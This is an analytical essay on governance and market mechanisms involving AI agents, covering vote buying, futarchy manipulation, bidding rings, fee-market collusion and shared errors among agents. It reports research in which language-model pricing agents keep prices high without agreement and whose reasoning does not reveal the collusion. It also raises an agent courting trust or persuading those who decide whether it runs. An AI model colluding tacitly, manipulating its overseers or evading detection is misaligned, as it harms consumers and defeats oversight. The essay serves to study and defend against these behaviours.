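In MACI, a seller can show a buyer an encrypted vote for A but can't prove that the vote is valid, because an earlier message may have replaced the seller's key. According to MACI's documentation, this protection requires an honest coordinator, who can read every vote. A dishonest coordinator could reveal votes to buyers but could not falsify the count or leave votes out.

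A reply to Buterin's post pointed out a weakness at the start of voting. Whoever posts the first message can prove that no earlier key change exists, then cancel the key and sell the proof. In response, Buterin proposed having the software change every voter's key as soon as voting opens.

Selling the key itself is a more serious problem. Normally the seller could keep a copy and change the key before the buyer used it, but secure hardware can hold the key and prevent the seller from using it. *Liquefaction* (2024) calls this key encumbrance. The paper discusses a countermeasure in which voters prove that they know their keys and can use them without restriction.

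That test would exclude some well-protected AI agents. Keeping an agent's key inside secure hardware stops a hijacker from copying it, but also makes the key indistinguishable from one its owner has rented out. A buyer could also pay the agent's operator to change the votes without moving the key. Ballot secrecy, which hinders vote buyers, would then protect the operator, because a user who couldn't inspect the ballot would have no proof of the sale, and a contract would have no grounds to take the operator's bond.

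### Futarchy

Futarchy, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, uses markets instead of votes to choose policies. A group agrees on a measure of success, markets forecast that measure under each option, and the group adopts the option forecast to do best. There are no votes to buy, and traders risk losing money if they are wrong.

MetaDAO runs decision markets on the Solana blockchain and judges each proposal by its expected effect on the price of the DAO's own token. Traders in a "pass" market forecast the price if the proposal passes, and traders in a "fail" market forecast it if the proposal fails. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* describes a rule under which a proposal passes only if the average price in the "pass" market is at least 3% higher than in the "fail" market. If the averages are $10.40 and $10.00, the proposal passes, and MetaDAO refunds all trades in the "fail"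 market. If they are $10.20 and $10.00, the proposal fails because the difference is only 2%.

The threshold makes these markets poorly suited to small decisions. *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* put the market value of MetaDAO's own token at $57–59 million in April 2026. A proposal expected to add $500,000 would raise that value by less than 1%, so it would fail.

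Refunds also let manipulators move prices cheaply. Suppose both prices should be $10.00 and someone wants the proposal to pass. They could buy in the "pass" market until its average price reaches $10.30, but they will have overpaid if the proposal passes. They could instead sell in the "fail" market until its average falls to $9.70. If the proposal then passes, those trades are void and cost only fees and temporarily tied-up funds. The manipulator loses money on the trades only if others buy enough at the low price to make the proposal fail.

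Colebrander and Nave report irregular price spikes in past MetaDAO markets and warn that one large trader can sway a thinly traded market. MetaDAO has since tried to increase liquidity in its decision markets. It now lends them part of a token's ordinary trading pool, according to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*.

### Paying for forecasts about the option nobody chose

MetaDAO settles its markets as soon as the decision is made, so traders forecast a price, not the policy's eventual effects. Butter, which uses markets to award grants, waits to settle them until someone can measure a funded project's results. But a rejected project produces no such results, so a forecaster can make false claims about it without losing money.

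Suppose a vault will lend to borrower A or borrower B, whichever is forecast to be more likely to repay. An expert can revise the forecasts and receives $10,000 times the reduction in squared error, but only for the borrower the vault chooses.

| | Current forecast | Expert's true estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A repays | 75% | 80% |
| B repays | 30% | 70% |

If the expert is honest, the vault lends to A, and the expert expects to earn only 0.05² × $10,000 = $25 because the forecast for A was already nearly right. If the expert instead puts A at 60% and B at 70%, the vault lends to B. The false forecast for A costs the expert nothing, and the expert expects to earn 0.4² × $10,000 = $1,600 for correcting the forecast for B.

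*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the option with the best forecast can't guarantee honest reports, but giving every option some chance of being chosen can. *Replication Markets* (2020) uses this approach to choose which scientific studies to repeat, and divides each payment by the probability that the organisers would select that study. If the vault does the same, the selection probability cancels out of the expert's average earnings, so the expert gains nothing by changing the vault's choice.

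| Expert's expected payment | Vault always picks the better forecast | Vault picks it 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | $25 | $1,625 |
| False report of 60% for A | $1,600 | $1,225 |

The vault now makes the worse loan 5% of the time, which lowers the average chance of repayment by half a percentage point. The payments also become extreme. Without scaling, the expert would gain $4,000 if B repaid and lose $4,000 if it defaulted. Dividing by 5% turns these amounts into $80,000, and reducing B's chance of selection to 1% would turn them into $400,000. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) identifies both problems. A DAO that didn't screen proposals first would also sometimes have to carry out one that everybody expected to empty the treasury.

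The same paper suggests paying experts to forecast a proxy that is observable whichever option wins. For the vault, the proxy might be whether each borrower repays its other lenders. The vault could then always choose the option with the better forecast, but the choice would be only as good as the proxy.

### MetaDAO's record and AI forecasters

MetaDAO has lasted longer than many governance projects. Pine Analytics reports that it had its first quarter of operating income at the end of 2025, with $2.51 million in fees. Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model* describes limited adoption before Sanctum became the first Solana project to move all its governance to MetaDAO. Sanctum's first market drew more than 200 trades in three hours. These figures don't measure the quality of decisions, which is hard to judge because nobody can observe what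 the rejected proposals would have done. Markets also don't have complete control, because any three of six key holders can remove or cancel proposals, according to Blockworks.

Ordinary prediction markets have a stronger record. Fortune (2026) reports a study in which the median and most likely forecasts on the exchange Kalshi correctly predicted every Federal Reserve decision the day before the meeting. But those markets always settle, and the Federal Reserve doesn't base its decisions on them.

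AI systems could add informed traders to decision markets. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports that a team of the best bots statistically tied with professional forecasters. More accurate forecasters would make thin markets harder to manipulate, but they would also be better at recognising when a false forecast is profitable.

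### Voting on whether an agent may run

People could also vote on the agent itself. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose that the people an AI agent affects should decide, one period at a time, whether it may run and how much computing power it gets. Those who benefit contribute money to an "authorise" side, and those it harms contribute to a "halt" side. Each side's support is

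(sum of the square roots of its contributions)².

In their example, five backers contribute 4 each and one objector contributes 36. The backers' support is (5 × 2)² = 100, against 36 for the objector, so the backers win although they contributed only 20. The agent runs if the backers' lead exceeds a set margin, their support reaches a minimum and the agent has a current safety certificate. Starting requires a larger lead than continuing, which prevents the agent from repeatedly switching on and off. The decision is issued as a signed licence that the agent's chips enforce. The licence also limits computing power, and no amount of support can raise that limit.

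The formula has the same weakness as quadratic voting. If the objector splits the 36 among four accounts, the halt side's support becomes (4 × 3)² = 144, and the agent stops. Chandra and colleagues assume that someone has already verified that each contributor is a different person.

Their main incentive result concerns which side people support. If the agent runs, the mechanism spends the contributions. If it doesn't, contributors get their money back plus a bonus, which is larger for those who contributed early. Let v be the value to a person of having the agent run, c the contribution and b the bonus. The person prefers that the agent run if

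v − c ≥ b.

The condition never holds for someone the agent harms, because v is negative, so that person has no reason to back the authorise side. It holds for someone who benefits only if the contribution plus the bonus is at most v. Suppose v is 10 and c is 6. With a bonus of 3, the person gains 4 if the agent runs and 3 if it doesn't. With a bonus of 5, the person gains more if the agent doesn't run, and so has a reason to pay the halt side.

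This result does not show that people contribute as much as the agent's operation is worth to them. Chandra and colleagues also prove that the agent runs if and only if its broad support sufficiently outweighs the opposition, but their proof assumes that people know one another's valuations, are willing to contribute up to a limit based on their own valuations, and settle on an efficient equilibrium.

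The mechanism also needs a trusted judge of harm, because the agent's deployer posts a bond that goes to objectors whom the agent has harmed. Secure chips can attest which model ran and how much computing power it used, but not whether it harmed anyone. An auditor or a court-like process must decide that, subject to challenge and appeal.

Errors by the judge would also weaken the incentive result. If a person benefits from the agent and knows that it will run no matter which side they pay, moving their contribution to the halt side costs them nothing and makes them eligible for compensation. Even a 1% chance of wrongly receiving $1,000 is worth $10 on average.

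Chandra and colleagues consider agents that manage DAO treasuries a strong fit for their model, partly because outcomes such as a loss of funds are easy to verify. But computing power is a poor measure of what such an agent can do, since a single transaction that needs very little of it could move the whole treasury. The treasury's contract would still have to limit each transfer.

The paper leaves open the problem that an agent might influence the people who decide whether it runs. It could behave well until it had won their trust, or it could persuade them directly. In the paper's example, persuading five more people to contribute 4 each would raise the agent's support from 100 to 400.

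## Collusion and shared errors among many agents

In a second-price auction, truthful bidding is best for each bidder acting alone, but two bidders acting together can do better. Suppose a vault sells a position with a reserve (minimum) price of 40,000 USDC, and firms A and B value it at 100,000 and 90,000 USDC. If both bid truthfully, A wins and pays 90,000. If B stays out, A pays only 40,000 and can give B half of the 50,000 it saves.

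| | Both bid truthfully | B stays out for a payment of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| A's gain | 10 | 35 |
| B's gain | 0 | 25 |
| Vault's revenue | 90 | 40 |

Raising the reserve to 80 would limit the vault's loss from this bidding ring to 10, but the position would go unsold if nobody valued it at 80 or more.

### How a contract can hold a ring together

B gains nothing by breaking its promise, because A still bids 100 and B could win only by paying 100 for something it values at 90. A might break its promise to pay B, but a smart contract can prevent this. A deposits 25 in advance, and the contract releases the money to B if A wins at 40.

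Rings are less stable when winners pay their own bids in a sealed auction. A would bid only 40, so B could bid 41 and gain 49 instead of 25. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, note that antitrust practitioners often recommend sealed bids for this reason. In an open ascending auction, ring members can immediately see when another member cheats and bid against it. The clock auctions that reduced language models' bidding errors may therefore make it easier for rings to enforce their agreements.

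A contract can also stabilise the sealed-bid ring. If B posts a bond of 30 and loses it by cheating, its gain from cheating falls from 49 to 19, which is less than the promised 25. B could bid from an unknown account, so the contract would have to take the bond whenever A failed to win at 40, even if an outsider won.

The same kind of contract can support useful cooperation. Suppose two vaults each need to sell 10 million USDC worth of a thinly traded token, with these losses:

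| | Other vault sells slowly | Other vault sells at once |
|---|---|---|
| Sell slowly | 5% | 25% |
| Sell at once | 3% | 20% |

Each vault does better by selling at once, whatever the other does, so both sell at once and lose 20%. If each vault posts a bond of more than 500,000 USDC that it forfeits if it sells early, selling slowly becomes the better choice, and both lose only 5%. This contract works in the same way as the bidding ring but differs in its effect on outsiders, which the contract's code cannot assess.

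Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, call such contracts commitment devices and warn about their weaknesses. The block producer, which chooses and orders the transactions in a block, can see the vaults' sales coming and trade ahead of them. Anyone who vouches for an agent's code could take a bribe to lie about it. One operator could pose as several agents. Sun and colleagues also cite experiments in which an agent learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from cooperation.

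### Side deals with the block producer

On-chain agents also compete for space in the next block. Users offer fees, and the block producer acts as auctioneer, but it can invent bids, ignore real ones or make a private deal with a bidder. Chung and Shi (2021), in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, asked whether any fee rule could prevent all of this. They call the producer a miner and define three properties:

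- User incentive compatibility: truthful bidding is a dominant strategy for each user, provided the miner follows the rule.
- Miner incentive compatibility: the miner can't gain by breaking the rule, for example by adding fake bids.
- c-side-contract-proofness: the miner and up to c users can't increase their combined gain by departing from honest behaviour.

Chung and Shi proved that if a block can hold only a limited number of transactions, no useful fee rule can combine user incentive compatibility with resistance to a deal between the miner and even one user. The only rule with both properties confirms no transactions and pays the miner nothing. The proof doesn't require miner incentive compatibility, and it covers rules that use randomness or burn part of the fees. It assumes that each user has a single value for getting a transaction confirmed, that everyone considers only the current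 block, and that an unconfirmed bid costs nothing.

The second-price auction fails here as it did with the dishonest auctioneer earlier, because the miner can get a losing user to raise the bid that sets the price and then share the extra revenue with that user.

The general proof has two steps:

1. Under a truthful rule, changing a bid without changing whether it wins doesn't affect that user's own gain. If the change raised the miner's revenue, the two could agree on it and share the profit. Revenue can't jump at the winning threshold either, because a user there loses almost nothing by switching sides. The miner's revenue therefore can't depend on anyone's bid. It would be zero if everyone bid zero, so it must always be zero.
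2. When a block is full, some user may be left out despite being willing to pay more than the price. The miner can ignore other bids until the rule admits this user. The miner earns nothing either way, so the pair gains.

With unlimited block space, only the first step applies. A rule can then have all three properties, but the miner must receive none of the fees. Ethereum comes close by setting a base fee and burning it. When too many users are willing to pay the base fee, the rule works roughly like a first-price auction, and truthful bidding is no longer best. In *Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, Chung, Roughgarden and Shi (2024) found that 5,840 of 256,595 blocks in early 2024, about 2.3%, were full. They list price swings as one cause of congestion, so a vault's agent may have to guess rival bids just when it most needs to trade.

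Later work has tried weaker requirements. Chung and colleagues required only that the miner and all users, acting together, be unable to take money from the protocol. Even this condition is incompatible with truthful bidding and miner incentive compatibility when blocks are finite. It becomes achievable if the rule asks users to bid something other than their true values, but the researchers call their example contrived. Gafni and Yaish (2024), in *Barriers to Collusion-resistant Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, confirmed the impossibility for all deterministic rules and some randomised ones.

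Another approach is to count the cost of a fake bid, since a later block may confirm and charge for it. Chung and Shi's "burning second-price auction" relies on this cost. Suppose a block has four places and the bids are 10, 8, 7 and 5. The three highest bidders pay 5 each, the miner receives 5, and the protocol burns the other 10. If the miner gets the fourth user to bid 6, the miner earns 1 more, but in the worst case that user later pays 6 for a transaction worth 5, so the pair gains nothing.

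Protecting against larger colluding groups reduces the number of transactions a block can confirm. If a fake bid costs only half the worst-case amount and the miner may collude with five users, the rule can confirm only 10 of every 100 eligible transactions, chosen at random.

The miner can also threaten users. *Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg, 2025) gives the example of a miner that excludes anyone who doesn't privately pay it $5. Ethereum's rule doesn't prevent this, but a second-price auction with encrypted bids does if the bids stay secret until the miner has chosen which to include. The auction also has the first two properties in the list, but it can't stop deals between a miner and users who trust each other with their true values. Ganesh and colleagues proved in an earlier paper that no rule can have all of these properties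 at once, even with encryption.

### High prices without an agreement

Agents that interact repeatedly may keep prices high without any contract or conversation. Suppose two agents sell the same service. Each earns 10 per period while both charge a high price. An agent that undercuts the other earns 15 once, then 6 per period in the price war that follows. If β is the value today of a dollar received one period later, keeping the price high is worthwhile when

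10 ÷ (1 − β) ≥ 15 + 6β ÷ (1 − β),

which means that β must be at least 5/9. Patient sellers can therefore sustain high prices, provided that each can see when the other cuts its price. Public blockchains make that easy.

Most experiments before 2025 used Q-learning programs, which estimate the value of each action by trial and error. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Calvano and others in which such programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes two practical barriers: these programs often need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them. Language models avoid much of that training, and Fish and colleagues reported that these models also kept prices high.

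Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied trading instead of pricing. In their simulations, Q-learning traders know an asset's value, but trading heavily moves the price against them, so they all earn more if each holds back. In 1,000 simulated sessions with little random trading, their profits were about 10% above the competitive level, three-quarters of the way to what a perfect cartel would earn.

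The trading programs reached high profits in two ways. When there was little random trading and many investors paid no attention to information about the asset, the programs learned to trade aggressively after a large price movement, which punished any program that had traded too much. When random trading was heavy, unlucky losses led the programs to abandon aggressive trades that were profitable on average. They all became too cautious, which kept profits high without any punishment.

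The column *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the Wharton paper says there was none. The dispute is partly about a word, but it matters for remedies. A threat to punish the other traders would not work against programs that are cautious only because they learned badly.

### Which differences break up high prices

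In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave different goals and data to sellers based on the language model DeepSeek-R1. Each seller saw its own prices, sales and profits, but not the demand formula.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data about its rival, one with less | 7% |
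| Two patient sellers, one on a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Pairing a larger model with a smaller one hardly affected the price, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Adding a third seller slowed coordination but raised prices even further. Counting competitors or models is therefore an unreliable way to rule out collusion.

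How an operator connects a model to the market also matters. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper seller gets all the customers. Agents that set a new price every period and saw the full history of rival prices could keep prices high. Agents that updated their pricing plan every 25 periods, using summaries of their own profits, moved towards the competitive price. Conventional learning programs ended at competitive prices in 25 of 28 pairings, though some took millions of periods. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

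### Testing whether anyone would punish a price cut

A high price doesn't show that a cartel is enforcing it. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for enforcement by copying a running market, forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and comparing its rival's behaviour in the two markets. For example, if both sellers charged 1.81 and one was forced to cut its price by 10%, to 1.63, a rival that matched the cut would charge 1.63 in the next period.

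They trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, against one of two scripted rivals and then paired it with a copy of itself. The first three rows show one training run of each kind.

| | Trained against a rival that copies its last price | Trained against a rival that often undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| Profit compared with competition | 1.50 times | 1.49 times |
| Response to a 10% cut | None | Matches it fully |
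| Effect on the seller that cuts | Gains 39% of one period's competitive profit | Loses 18% |
| Training runs whose copies enforced high prices | 0 of 3 | 4 of 9 |

An investigator looking only at prices and profits could not tell these two pairs apart. In the left-hand column, each model had learned to act to avoid a punishment that its copy would never carry out. Enforcement was weak even in the right-hand column, where price cuts of up to 5% were profitable although the rival matched them.

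Among nine language models that Tran and Yu prompted but did not train, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Other models wrote about price wars in up to 16% of responses but never started one. Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in *Faithful yet Collusive* and also concluded that reading an agent's reasoning is not enough to detect collusion.

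All these results come from simplified markets, and Tran and Yu trained only small models. Goldstein (2026), who co-wrote the trading study, told a European Central Bank forum that field data are scarce, but that experiments on AI raise fewer doubts about real-world relevance than experiments on people. This is partly right because a laboratory can run the same software as a trading firm. But the laboratory would also have to reproduce the number of sellers, their time horizons and the data they saw, since these changed the outcomes too. Keppo and colleagues cite a field study by Assad and others in which pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all local competitors had adopted them.

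### Penalties, informers and market design

A fine, like a bond, can deter a ring if it is large enough relative to the chance of detection. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation in which a penalty for pricing above the market average almost eliminated collusion among Q-learning programs. The simulation's designers wrote the penalty into the learning rule. In a real market, the fine would fall on the operator, who would then have to change the agent.

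Leniency programmes reward the first member of a cartel to confess. Suppose a ring earns each of two operators 50,000 USDC, and an investigator has a 10% chance of proving it and fining each of them 200,000. Staying silent is worth an average of 30,000 if neither confesses. If the first to confess avoids the fine but must return the 50,000, confessing is worth nothing. An operator would confess only if it thought there was more than a one-in-six chance that the other would confess first. A reward of more than 30,000 would make confessing worthwhile even for an operator certain that the other would stay silent. However, someone could set up a fake ring between two of their own accounts, report it from one, and leave too little in the other to pay the fine.

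Idowu and colleagues expect leniency to work particularly well against collusion without communication, because each agent would factor in the risk that another might report it. That seems doubtful for agents like those in Tran and Yu's experiments. Some kept prices high by following a fixed rule that ignored the rival, so they had no agreement to confess.

Intent is hard to prove for the same reason. Fortune (2025) reports that regulators have traditionally looked for communication between people. AI agents may exchange no messages, and an investigator can't easily trace a high price to particular model weights or training runs. A penalty that ignored intent would avoid this problem but could punish operators whose agents raised prices independently, for example because costs had risen. Idowu and colleagues add that a developer could change a penalised model by 1% and release it under a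 new name.

Tran and Yu's test doesn't require proof of intent. An investigator could copy the public state of a blockchain and run the suspected agents on the copy, as Cai and colleagues' system did with DAO proposals. The operators would still have to provide the models, prompts and stored notes, perhaps as a condition of posting a bond. If one agent punished another's price cut, hiding or delaying price information might break up the arrangement. If an agent charged too much because it had misread the market, the obvious remedy would be a better prompt or more training. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion, but an operator that profits from high prices has little reason to include one.

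Market design can make collusion harder before it starts. Idowu and colleagues describe a container-shipping case in which the European Commission made companies stop announcing non-binding future price increases. An on-chain auction can similarly keep bids secret until it closes, but vault fees have to be public because depositors need to compare them. Attracting more competitors may also help if they are independent, since five vaults under one operator would only appear to compete.

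### Five votes or one vote five times

Agents can also fail together without colluding. Suppose a vault moves money only when at least three of five agents approve, and each agent makes the wrong choice 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance of a wrong majority is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵,

or about 0.12%. If all five are copies that make the same mistakes, the chance is 5%, the same as for a single agent. An attacker who finds a text that hijacks one copy can probably hijack all five.

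Real agents fall somewhere between judging independently and all sharing one judgement. In a simple model, agents share one judgement with probability c and judge independently otherwise, so the correlation between any two agents' errors is c.

| Correlation between errors | Chance of a wrong majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% |
| 0.2 | 1.1% |
| 0.77 | 3.9% |
| 1 | 5% |

The figure of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between the errors of pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training did not lower the correlations. Part of the correlation comes from the questions themselves, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The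 study also measured errors in probabilities rather than yes-or-no votes, so the table only illustrates what such a correlation could do.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. On another set, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different architectures. Using the best model from each of several companies may therefore provide less protection against shared errors than it appears to.

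Shared errors also weaken AI juries. With an error correlation of 0.77, the earlier jury of five evaluators would be right only 83% of the time instead of 94%. The operator's bond would rise from $113,100 to about $150,300, and its yearly fee from $12,200 to $32,700. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading others marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes, which inflated the scores of weaker models.

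An operator can measure shared errors by counting how often two agents fail together on its own tasks. If each agent fails in 5% of 10,000 test cases, both would fail in about 25 cases if their errors were independent, and in about 390 if their errors had a correlation of 0.77. The test should include unusual market conditions, because agents that differ on ordinary days may still fail together in a crash.

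### When many vaults leave at once

Suppose 20 vaults, each worth $50 million, have each lent $10 million in the same market. Borrowers have taken $160 million of this, which leaves $40 million in cash. Each vault's contract lets its agent move at most 2% of the vault, or $1 million, per hour. If one agent mistakes a brief price movement for a collapse, it withdraws $1 million in the first hour, and the market still has $39 million in cash. If all 20 agents make the same mistake, they withdraw $20 million an hour, and the cash runs out after two hours.

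Every transaction stays within its vault's limit. The vaults' remaining $160 million is stuck until borrowers repay or new lenders arrive. Interest rates rise when cash runs out, and borrowers may have to sell their collateral to repay their loans. Those sales could push the collateral's price down far enough to make the false alarm come true. Slashing the operators' bonds afterwards would not bring the cash back, and a shared fault could cause many bonds to be slashed at once.

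Agents can also enter a market together, as curators' automated strategies did after the USR theft, when they all responded to the same high interest rates.

An agent that thinks the alarm is probably false may still reasonably withdraw if it expects the others to take all the cash. A market could reduce this pressure by collecting withdrawal requests for an hour and paying them in proportion to their size. If all 20 vaults asked for their full $10 million, each would receive $2 million, however fast its agent was. Agents would then have time to check the alarm before deciding. But a vault that urgently needed cash for its own depositors would also have to wait, and might receive only a fifth of what it asked for.

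Twenty simultaneous withdrawals might look like a coordinated attack to an outsider. Investigators could use Tran and Yu's approach here too, by rerunning the hour in a copy of the market and preventing one agent from withdrawing. If the other 19 still left at the same moment, they were probably reacting to the same signal. If they stayed, that agent's withdrawal probably set off the rest, either through an agreement or because each agent feared being last.
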